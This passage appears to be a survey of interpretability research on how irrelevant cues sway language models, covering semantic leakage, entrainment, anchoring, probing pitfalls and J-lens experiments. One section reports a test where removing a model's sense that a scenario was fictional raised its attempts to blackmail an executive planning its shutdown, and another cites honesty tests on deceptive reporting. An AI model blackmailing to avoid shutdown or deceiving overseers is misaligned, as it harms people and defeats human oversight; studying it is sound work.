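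The Leak-Rate is the average score, written as a percentage. If "school bus driver" has a similarity of 0.4 to "yellow" and the control output "teacher" has 0.2, the pair scores 1 because "school bus driver" is closer to "yellow". If a concept had no influence, the output would be closer to it than the control about half the time, so a Leak-Rate of 50% is chance.

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts about colours, animals, food, occupations and similar subjects, and ran them on 13 GPT and Llama models at four temperatures, usually ten times each. Every model showed leakage on all three similarity measures, with Leak-Rates from 61.2% to 85.5%. GPT-4o, for example, scored 70%, 77% or 85% depending on the measure. The Leak-Rate also does not measure the size of the effect, so a barely noticeable shift counts as much as an obvious one.

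Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions. For Llama 3 8B, the Leak-Rate rose from 69.6% to 78.1% by one measure. The increase was statistically significant for every model except Llama 2 13B. The experiment recorded only outputs, so it does not explain why tuning has this effect.

The Leak-Rate doesn't quite match the definition of leakage, which requires a comparison with what people would write after the same words. The control shows only what the model writes without the concept. A human author who mentions that a man likes yellow may well have a reason to bring it up again.

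Smilga (2025) takes up this objection in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, which tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the original 109 prompts, their Leak-Rates by one measure were 69%, 75%, 83% and 75%, from smallest to largest. The 3-billion-parameter model's high score came mostly from repeating the concept. The smallest model often ignored the concept, writing that the woman saw a tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black, emerald green or chestnut brown. The largest model wrote of a ghostly figure near the black house and a squirrel on the roof of the brown one. These continuations leak more, but they are better writing. The Leak-Rate also counts "She saw a green house" as leakage after "The house was painted green", although the repetition is justified. A high Leak-Rate is therefore good evidence that a concept influenced the output, but deciding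 whether the influence was undue takes judgement about the prompts.

### Traits that belong to someone else

Some leakage could come from reasonable inferences about what a person is like. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by giving the trait to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They compared 246 such prompts with versions where both sentences were about the same person, using eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The leak rate stayed well above 50% in all nine models when the names differed, and in four of them it was higher than when the names matched.

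A profile of one person is therefore unlikely to explain most leakage. The result is weaker evidence against the objection about coherence, because neighbouring sentences are usually related even when they are about different people.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took 124 stereotypically gendered concepts and wrote prompts in which someone either engaged with the concept ("shopped at a cosmetics store") or merely passed it. Walking past a cosmetics store is very weak evidence of a person's gender, so it should hardly affect the model's guess. But passing something associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, passing shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as engaging did.

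For the four models without instruction tuning, they also measured the probabilities of words such as "She" and "He" at the start of the next sentence:

$$\Delta\text{LOR} = \log\frac{P(\text{female} \mid \text{concept})}{P(\text{male} \mid \text{concept})} - \log\frac{P(\text{female} \mid \text{control})}{P(\text{male} \mid \text{control})}$$

With the sign reversed for male-associated concepts, the average was 0.81 when the person engaged with the concept and 0.66 when the concept was only in the scene. These values correspond to multiplying the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2 and 1.9. The experiment measured outputs, not internal activity, so the features behind the shift remain unknown.

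### Secrets that affect a story

An explicit instruction can also define which cues should not affect the output. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word. None of the stories contained its secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

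The guesses were right 79% of the time for Llama 4 Maverick, 78% for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 64% to 71% for two other models. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were right 42% and 45% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Holtzman and West interpret these below-chance results as inverted leakage, meaning that the model writes about things unlike the secret.

Stronger evidence of inversion comes from prompts that told the model to avoid all themes and images associated with the word. Six of the seven models then scored far below chance, including Opus 4.6 at 25% and GPT-5.4 at 9%. For example, when the secret word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4's 42% under the milder instruction. The 420 comparisons per model were not independent, because they came from pairs of only 15 words, and two other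 models that read the same stories scored 43% and 50%.

Telling the models to keep the word secret helped most of them hide it. Without that instruction, guesses of the word were right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models compared. For Opus, they were right 78% of the time with or without the instruction. When the researchers told models to focus on a second word instead, Llama 4 stopped leaking the first word and leaked the second.

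Leakage also requires that the model have some freedom in what to write. Short jokes showed no leakage, partly because models kept telling the same ones. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In the Llama family, stories by models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while guesses of the secret from a 70-billion-parameter model's stories were right 84% of the time. This fits Smilga's finding that very small models make less use of the context.

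### Contextual entrainment

Leakage depends on what a word means, but a word can also gain probability merely by appearing in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*, a study of GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. They put a sentence or a single token before a question such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". A sentence stating that bananas are white inside raised the score of "white", and the randomly chosen word "Promotion" raised its own score. Such words normally had probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, and appearing in the prompt could multiply these by 10 to 100.

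A random word cannot be relevant to mangoes, so this test distinguishes undue influence from proper influence more clearly than the leakage prompts do. The general tendency to favor words already in the prompt may still be useful, because a word that has appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again. Unlike copying by induction heads, entrainment can make a word more likely even when the words that preceded it are not repeated.

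But meaning affects how strong entrainment is. The false sentence "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than the true sentence "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". A distracting sentence can also improve the answer. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian before it made "Spanish" the most likely answer.

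To find an internal cause, Niu and colleagues multiplied the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B by a switch that was either 0 or 1. They trained the switches to lower the distracting word's score relative to the correct word's, while turning off as few heads as possible. Each type of fact needed its own set of 30 to 110 heads. For capital cities there were 36. On facts left out of this training, the average results were:

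| | Logit of correct word | Logit of distracting word | Average rank of distracting word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting context | 19.51 | 8.75 | 1,756.7 |
| Distracting context | 20.68 | 12.99 | 37.5 |
| Heads off, no distracting context | 19.49 | 7.87 | 1,707.3 |
| Heads off, distracting context | 21.21 | 8.01 | 1,289.6 |

The distracting context reduced the correct word's lead from 10.76 to 7.69 logits, which raises the distracting word's probability relative to the correct word's about 20-fold. Switching off the heads removed nearly all of the rise in the distracting word's score and lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about 3%. This is causal evidence that these heads contribute to entrainment. But with the heads off, the correct word's lead was 13.20 logits, larger than the 10.76 without distracting context. The training had selected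 heads that widen this lead when switched off, so some of them may do something other than entrainment.

The correct capital ranked first in all four conditions, so entrainment changed the probabilities here but not the top answer. The correct answer had a narrower lead for other facts. For the colour of a fruit's inside, the correct word led by only 0.97 logits after a distracting sentence. Switching off 56 attention heads increased that lead to 11.16 logits.

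Liu and Chu (2026) extended this work to whole sentences and 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. For a context sentence $c$ with $|c|$ tokens and a question $q$, they measured how much the presence of $c$ in the prompt raises the average log-probability of writing it as the answer:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\Big[\log \pi(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log \pi(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

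Here $\pi$ is the model's probability and $c_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the sentence already written. The average over six models was 2.02, so each token became about 7.5 times as likely. Part of this increase may come from induction heads, because after the first few tokens the model is continuing a sequence that has already occurred.

Liu and Chu searched for heads separately for 16 types of fact, then kept those selected in at least half of the searches. Switching off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, lowered the average to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01.

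Accuracy recovered much less. An unrelated but true statement before the question reduced the six models' average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads raised it only to 64.5%. Switching off the sets of heads chosen for each type of fact almost eliminated entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1%, perhaps because it also impaired the models when there was no distracting statement. Entrainment therefore seems to account for only part of the drop in accuracy that irrelevant text causes.

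Instruction tuning reduced this damage, although it had increased semantic leakage in the Llama models that Gonen and colleagues tested. Before tuning, an unrelated statement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 44.7%. After tuning, accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. Larger models were generally less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but more likely to favour other sentences on a similar topic. If leakage comes from this influence of topic, it could grow with model size even while literal entrainment declines.

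### Instructions to ignore a concept

An instruction not to use a concept has to name it, which may make the concept more active. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They told models to think about a concept, or to ignore it, while copying an unrelated sentence, and recorded how often the concept reached the top of the J-lens readout. Without either instruction, it almost never did. Telling models to ignore the concept made it appear more often, though much less often than telling them to think about it. They compare this to people thinking of a white bear after being told not to.

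The mention of the concept may itself explain the result. A bare mention could have almost as strong an effect as an instruction to think about the concept, so the word "ignore" probably reduced the effect of the mention without removing it. "Don't think about" reduced it less than the "ignore" phrasings did. The experiment shows that the concept was present inside the model, but not that it changed the text. The text did change in the secret-word study, but Holtzman and West did not look inside the models. Both results could come from the same process.

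### Irrelevant numbers

People who have just seen an arbitrary number tend to give estimates closer to it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied this effect in four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions. The sentence contained a number, which was either 15 or 49 for a question whose answer was 27 days. The model answered by choosing the letter of one of nine values, which always included both numbers. In the control prompts, a string of X's replaced the number. The slot machine has nothing to do with the question, so the model has no good reason to shift its answer towards the number.

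They measured the shift by comparing logits $z$:

$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{anchored prompt}} - m_{\text{control}}$$

A negative $\Delta m$ means that the anchor's letter became more likely relative to the correct one. The average was negative for all four models, but its size varied widely. For the untuned Llama model with low anchors, it was −0.12, which lowers the odds of the correct answer against the anchor by about 11%. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model with high anchors, it was −7.10, which lowers those odds by a factor of more than 1,000. High anchors raised this Qwen model's average estimate by 20% of the range of options, compared with 2% to 4% for the Llama models.

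To find the pathways responsible, Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP layers by their estimated effect on $m$. They then ran the control prompt, kept the activations along the top connections, and replaced all others with activations from the anchored prompt. If the kept connections carry the effect, the model should respond as though it had never seen the number. The share of the difference that a set of connections $C$ restores is

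$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $N$ stands for keeping all connections and $\emptyset$ for keeping none. In a summary over sets of different sizes, where 1 would be perfect, the best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97. Methods that ranked whole components reached at most 0.71. Some advantage is to be expected, because connections are smaller units than components, but the gap suggests that the effect does not come from a few "biased" heads.

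Within each model, low and high anchors affected the answer through much the same connections. These were mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen, and in earlier layers in Llama. Sets of connections found in a model before instruction tuning worked less reliably in the tuned version, and sets found in the tuned version worked less reliably in the original.

These interventions show that anchoring has an internal cause, at least when the anchor is also an answer option. The model might be matching the number in the slot machine sentence to the same number in the list of options. That would be closer to entrainment than to the biased estimates people make.

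### Cues about who is asking

A prompt can contain cues about its author, such as a slogan or a dialect. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' answers varied with such cues, and looks for an internal representation that could be responsible. Using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, Tam trained a probe for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict the author's party from the layer's activations. At layer 18 of 32, the probe scored the Republican tweet higher in about 94% of random pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet.

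Tam then removed or strengthened the probe's direction while the model completed 150 prompts about contested issues. When Tam pushed the model to the political left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with text describing the policy as more equitable and effective. When pushed to the right, it generated an apparently invented quotation in which a real congressman called the policy a "nightmare for taxpayers".

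The direction can therefore influence the opinions in a text, but not always as expected. Even when steered to the right, the model argued against repealing Obamacare, a position associated with Democrats. Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either. Without it, the model called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Partisan information may lie along several directions, or later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

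These results do not show that a cue about the user's identity activates the direction strongly enough to change an answer, because the steered prompts were unfinished sentences about policy and gave no information about a user. The results also do not establish when such a cue should change an answer. Some adaptation to the reader is helpful, for example when a child and a doctor ask about the same illness.

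### Problems that resemble familiar ones

The form of an entire prompt can be misleading too. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the final "Friday" to "Monday", so that the answer only requires counting the days. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions of each to nine models, ten times per model.

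| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle still contained a trick. Each altered riddle has a plain answer, and the scoring also accepted other logically valid answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models whose accuracy fell most. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least, and it usually switched to the literal reading, while every other model treated altered riddles as trick questions in more than a third of its answers. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

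Memorisation of the original riddles is a likely cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle, and some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is a correlation in behaviour, so to establish the internal cause, researchers would have to find features that represent the remembered answer and suppress them while the model reads the altered riddle.

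Liu and Chu recount an older example. In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that adding a single irrelevant clause substantially lowered accuracy on school arithmetic problems that models otherwise solved reliably. The clause doesn't change the correct answer, so it clearly shouldn't affect the model's answer. But those models are several generations old, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how current models behave.

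### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Grammar alone can also act as a cue. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which have the same sequence of parts of speech. The second question is meaningless, but the word "Paris" could suggest France even without the sentence pattern.

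To isolate the pattern, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models further on facts in which each type of relation had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries always used one pattern, for example, and facts about genres another. They then tested the facts in their usual pattern and in one from a different subject area. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, accuracy was:

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
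|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |

The model treated synonyms and antonyms almost alike, even though antonyms change the meaning. Its accuracy fell sharply, however, when the pattern came from another subject, so it had evidently learned to connect patterns with subjects. The pattern alone was not enough, since accuracy was only 13% with random words in the usual pattern. The nonsense question about Paris is therefore not typical of how these models behaved. The training data are a known cause of this dependence, but the experiment does not identify the features that carry it.

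Shaib and colleagues also tested models without adding such a correlation. When OLMo-2 7B classified the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% if the instruction used a pattern from another task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with synonyms, whichever pattern the instruction used. Its score with antonyms fell from 67% to 22%, but that drop is hard to interpret because the researchers' test for dependence on a pattern first requires high accuracy on prompts that keep their meaning. On a logical inference task, Llama 4's accuracy with synonyms fell only from 84% to 81%.

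## Testing whether a feature is represented and used

Many of the experiments on misleading cues showed that a cue changed the output but did not identify the features responsible. Finding an internal pattern that matches the cue would not be enough to identify them, because the model might not use that pattern. Researchers can make four increasingly strong claims about a property such as "this text is in Spanish", and each needs its own evidence.

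| Claim | Usual test | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability: activations reveal the property | A probe or a lens | The probe learns the task itself |
| Influence: changing the representation changes the output | Ablation, patching, steering or swapping | The change works through a pathway that is normally inactive |
| Specificity: the change affects only what depends on the property | The same change on other tasks, and random changes of the same size | The comparison tasks miss a side effect |
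| Coverage: the representation accounts for most of the behaviour | Removing it, or keeping it and replacing everything else | A second route takes over |

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Training can fit a probe's own weights to a distinction that the model does not represent. With activations of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can typically separate 3,000 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't always expose this. Suppose the probe has to tell nouns from verbs. The activation at a word usually reveals which word it is, so the probe could memorise that "table" is a noun and "bring" is a verb. It would then get both right in new sentences, even if the model had no feature for parts of speech.

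A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "table" is always A and "bring" is always B, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model cannot represent labels that someone made up after its training, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe. Researchers then compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

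If a large nonlinear probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 5 points. A linear probe that scored 94% and 60% would have a selectivity of 34 points, so it would be better evidence that the model represents parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

The J-lens uses no labels, but people can still read too much into its word lists. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applied it to the open model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26. According to the article, such a list looks convincing partly because the reader already knows the intended answer.

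### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe can find information that has no effect on the output. For example, Ma and Rui's probes recovered the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break in models where copying those activations hardly changed the rhyme.

Amnesic probing tests for use by removing what a probe finds. If the probe's direction is a vector $w$ of length 1, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ with

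$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

After the researcher removes one probe's direction, a second probe may still find the property along another, so the researcher trains new probes and removes their directions until no linear probe does better than chance. If the model's predictions stay the same, they probably did not depend on the information the probes found at that layer.

If removing the directions found by probes changes a model's predictions, the model may still not have used the property being tested. Removing many directions damages an activation whatever they represent, so the researcher also has to remove the same number of random directions for comparison. The probes' directions may also carry correlated properties. For example, directions that separate Spanish from English texts might also carry information about accented letters or places in Spain. Unchanged predictions do not prove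 that the model ignored the property, because a nonlinear representation of it may remain after the removal, or later layers may recompute it from other tokens.

### Interventions that work through a dormant pathway

Patching can change the output in the expected way even when the model normally produces that output by other means. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose that activations are 4 units higher along $a$ for Spanish texts than for French ones, but no later layer uses $a$. Later layers use $b$, and high values along it make the model answer "Spanish", but activations normally have the same value along $b$ for both languages. So neither direction explains how the model distinguishes the languages.

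A researcher who searches for the most effective direction might nevertheless find $v = (a + b)/\sqrt{2}$. Copying the coordinate along $v$ from a Spanish run, $h_S$, into a French run, $h_F$, changes the French activation by

$$\big(v \cdot (h_S - h_F)\big)\,v = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = 2a + 2b$$

The copy raises $b$ by 2, and the model may now answer "Spanish". The difference between the runs along $a$ determined the size of the change, but the change along $b$ produced the effect, through a pathway that was inactive in both original runs. Copying each direction separately would reveal the problem. Neither copy would have an effect, because nothing later in the model uses $a$ and the two runs have the same value along $b$.

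The risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction by searching for a large effect. J-lens vectors are somewhat safer because the lens fixes them in advance for all prompts. But the lens derives these vectors from their average effect on the output, so pushing activations along one could still make a model say a word that it would normally produce through a different computation.

### How specific and how complete an effect is

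A comparison task can show that an effect is broader than it first appears. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space content while Claude models described their own experience. The descriptions became more detached and mechanical, while random changes of the same size had little effect. Descriptions of another person opening an unexpected letter changed in the same way, so the effect was not specific to the models' reports about themselves and does not by itself show that the J-space supports a kind of introspection.

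Another of their experiments used a test in which an AI assistant can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario. When the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

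Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the interpretability of language models, questions this result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments that Anthropic invited. He suggests that removing the vectors may simply have kept the model from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, which would also change the text that follows. He still expects some real effect. A useful comparison would be to ban the words from the output without changing the activations directly.

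When a model has two routes to an answer, it is hard to measure how much of the behaviour each one accounts for. If either route is enough, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. If the researcher instead kept only one route and disabled everything else, each would seem to account for the entire behaviour. Percentages from the two tests therefore need not agree or add up to 100.

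Gurnee and colleagues came closer to measuring coverage by studying a change they had made to a model. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They then tested its honesty without interruptions, scoring it from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully dishonest). After the training, the J-lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly". They removed the vectors for these words from both the original and the trained model.

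| Test | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on work that contains a fabricated software bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the vectors reduced the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so these vectors account for most of the improvement. In the second, the original model also became less honest, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Testing only the trained model would have overstated the vectors' importance in the second test.

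### Used features predict errors better

Features that a model uses should also predict its behaviour in new conditions better than features that only correlate with that behaviour. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether a model's answers would be correct, mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits.

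One study predicts whether a model will answer a new prompt correctly by examining its internal processing. For each task, the study starts from steps that earlier research found models to follow, and locates the part of the residual stream that holds an intermediate result. Its main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the contents of this part from the run on the new prompt into runs on other prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs of those runs change as the copied result requires, the model has probably processed the new prompt in its usual way, so the method predicts a correct answer.

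They compared this with the model's confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Usual price prompts | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
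| Probe on the causally used part | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar prompts, both probes beat counterfactual simulation. When the currency format changed, which doesn't affect the answer, the probes lost most of their advantage over chance. Counterfactual simulation did almost as well as before, and it was the best method for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried across the tasks.

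The table also shows that a probe on the causally used part did only slightly better than one at the last token. Checking what that part does in another run helped more. But the method requires prior knowledge of how the model solves the task. On familiar prompts, it had no advantage over confidence for a broad set of multiple-choice questions whose mechanism is poorly understood. Some representations in early layers had strong effects on the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes wrong later.

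### One property in several representations

A representation can influence one task and have no effect on another that depends on the same property. For example, Claude still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish after its representations of "Spanish" and "French" were swapped. Gurnee and colleagues tested the same swap with several kinds of question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
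|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether a passage with an inserted French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap in essentially every trial, while the model's output on the last two tasks hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often for every task, so its presence there did not show whether the model was using it.

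The model could still detect the language from the passage's own tokens, but it could also do so when it had to name the language, and in that task its answer followed the swap. It seems to have at least two ways of using the fact that a text is in Spanish, and only one of them depends on the J-space at the question.

In a second experiment, the property was the line width of a text, measured in characters. Continuing a text with lines of equal width requires knowing when to start a new line. Claude started new lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in its J-lens readout. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the width, numbers appeared at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter of the number, Claude answered "F" (for "forty-six"), and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never wrote one.

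The swap that changed the reported width from 46 to 65 also changed this letter to "S", but it did not move the line break. The pattern held across eleven passages. The unmoved line break is weak evidence on its own, since a swap changes almost nothing when the original concept is absent from the J-space. The absence is more informative, because the model must have tracked the width in some form that the J-lens did not show.

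Pairs of questions about the same text gave a similar result for grammar. In one pair, when the researchers asked for the next word of a passage, the model chose the adjective "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When they asked for that word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. In another pair, "past" appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place, although the model's output was consistent with the tense in both cases. The passages were identical within each pair, so the difference must come from the question.

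A property may therefore still influence the model when the word for it is missing from the J-lens. These comparisons also don't show that the model has a single hidden feature for "adjective". It might choose an adjective because many narrower features favour particular words that fit.

One concept can also have different roles in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues found a task in which the model needed J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept and those in later layers to name it. They also cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models represented the same facts about a person or thing differently depending on whether the text was currently about that person or thing. The models could answer explicit questions only from the representation used for the current one.

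### The J-space part and the remainder

Swapping J-lens vectors shows that they influence an answer, but some other part of the activation might influence it just as much. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of concepts without the J-lens and split each into a J-space part and a remainder.

For a naming task, researchers recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector, a combination of 16 J-lens vectors, contained only 6% to 7% of its variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they tried to swap that item for another in the model's activations. They counted a swap as successful if it brought the new item into the model's top five answers.

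For two-hop prompts like the one about the animal that spins webs, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same unstated concept in different ways. Here the J-space part used 25 vectors and usually contained 10% to 15% of the variance. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the new concept ranked first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-hop prompts |
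|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's representation | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space. Most of the effect of swapping the remainder disappeared, so the swap had apparently worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

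The naming result follows partly from the method, because the J-lens selects directions that make a model say particular words. The researchers also gave all the naming swaps the same length, even though the J-space part of the original vectors is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The two-hop result is better evidence that the J-space takes part in reasoning, because the concept that changes is not the word the model has to say.

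A small part of the variance can have a large effect if later layers respond to it strongly. In the middle of the network, the next MLP layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But the experiment covers only concepts the researchers could identify and average over many prompts. It doesn't show that all reasoning passes through the J-space, and the remaining 6% could come from a route the J-lens misses.

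### Removing the strongest J-lens directions

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-space without choosing a concept in advance. At every token, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors, over either a narrower or a wider range of layers. They left in place the components for the ten words the model would normally have given the highest probability of coming next, to avoid deleting the answer directly.

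Sonnet 4.5 normally solved almost all the two-hop prompts, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers. On ordinary text, the same kind of removal changed the most likely next word much less often. The removal spared the likely next words, which helps to preserve ordinary predictions, but this cannot explain the difference because it also spared the answers to the two-hop prompts.

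When removing the J-space content changed an ordinary prediction, the original prediction had often depended on something the text only implied, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model still wrote fluently but chose a more generic continuation.

The damage varied widely across fourteen tasks. The model could still judge sentiment, find the odd one out, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage almost as well as before. It performed well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 at solving analogies, summarising, translating, recalling facts without answer options and writing sonnets. School arithmetic suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that written steps replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold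 in the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks a model can still do without the J-space as "automatic", but they also suggest defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition. Predicting which tasks will need it would be more useful, but they say they have no general way to do so.

In a narrower intervention, the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that seemed most specialised in moving J-space content between tokens. This reduced the rate at which the model reported a concept implanted in its activations from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. Switching off the selected heads changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

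### Limits, outside comments and replications

The J-lens reveals little in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens does not work there. Even in the middle layers, they cannot interpret some of the word lists. They also do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They chose the boundary between reasoning and preparing the next word after looking at the data.

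The outside commentators found the work important but disagreed with parts of the interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, point out that the estimate of about 25 concepts active at once may be too high, because several J-lens vectors can describe one idea. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, do not consider the case for a global workspace conclusive. Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but thinks the J-space only approximates it.

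In his part of the commentary, Nanda also reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He concludes that the core claims hold, but the individual results were mixed. Swapping a concept had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The multilingual experiments worked for reading concepts and for changing them. Instructing the model to think about a concept had moderate success. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model.

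A more specific doubt is whether models in the two-hop experiment work out the unstated concept before the answer. In Claude, swapping the concept took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answer, which was a main reason to believe that the model works out the concept first. In Qwen, swapping the concept changed the answer, but swapping the vectors for the answers themselves worked better throughout. Nanda explains the alternative with a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then add "French" and "capital" in parallel, without first identifying the country. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to require two steps.

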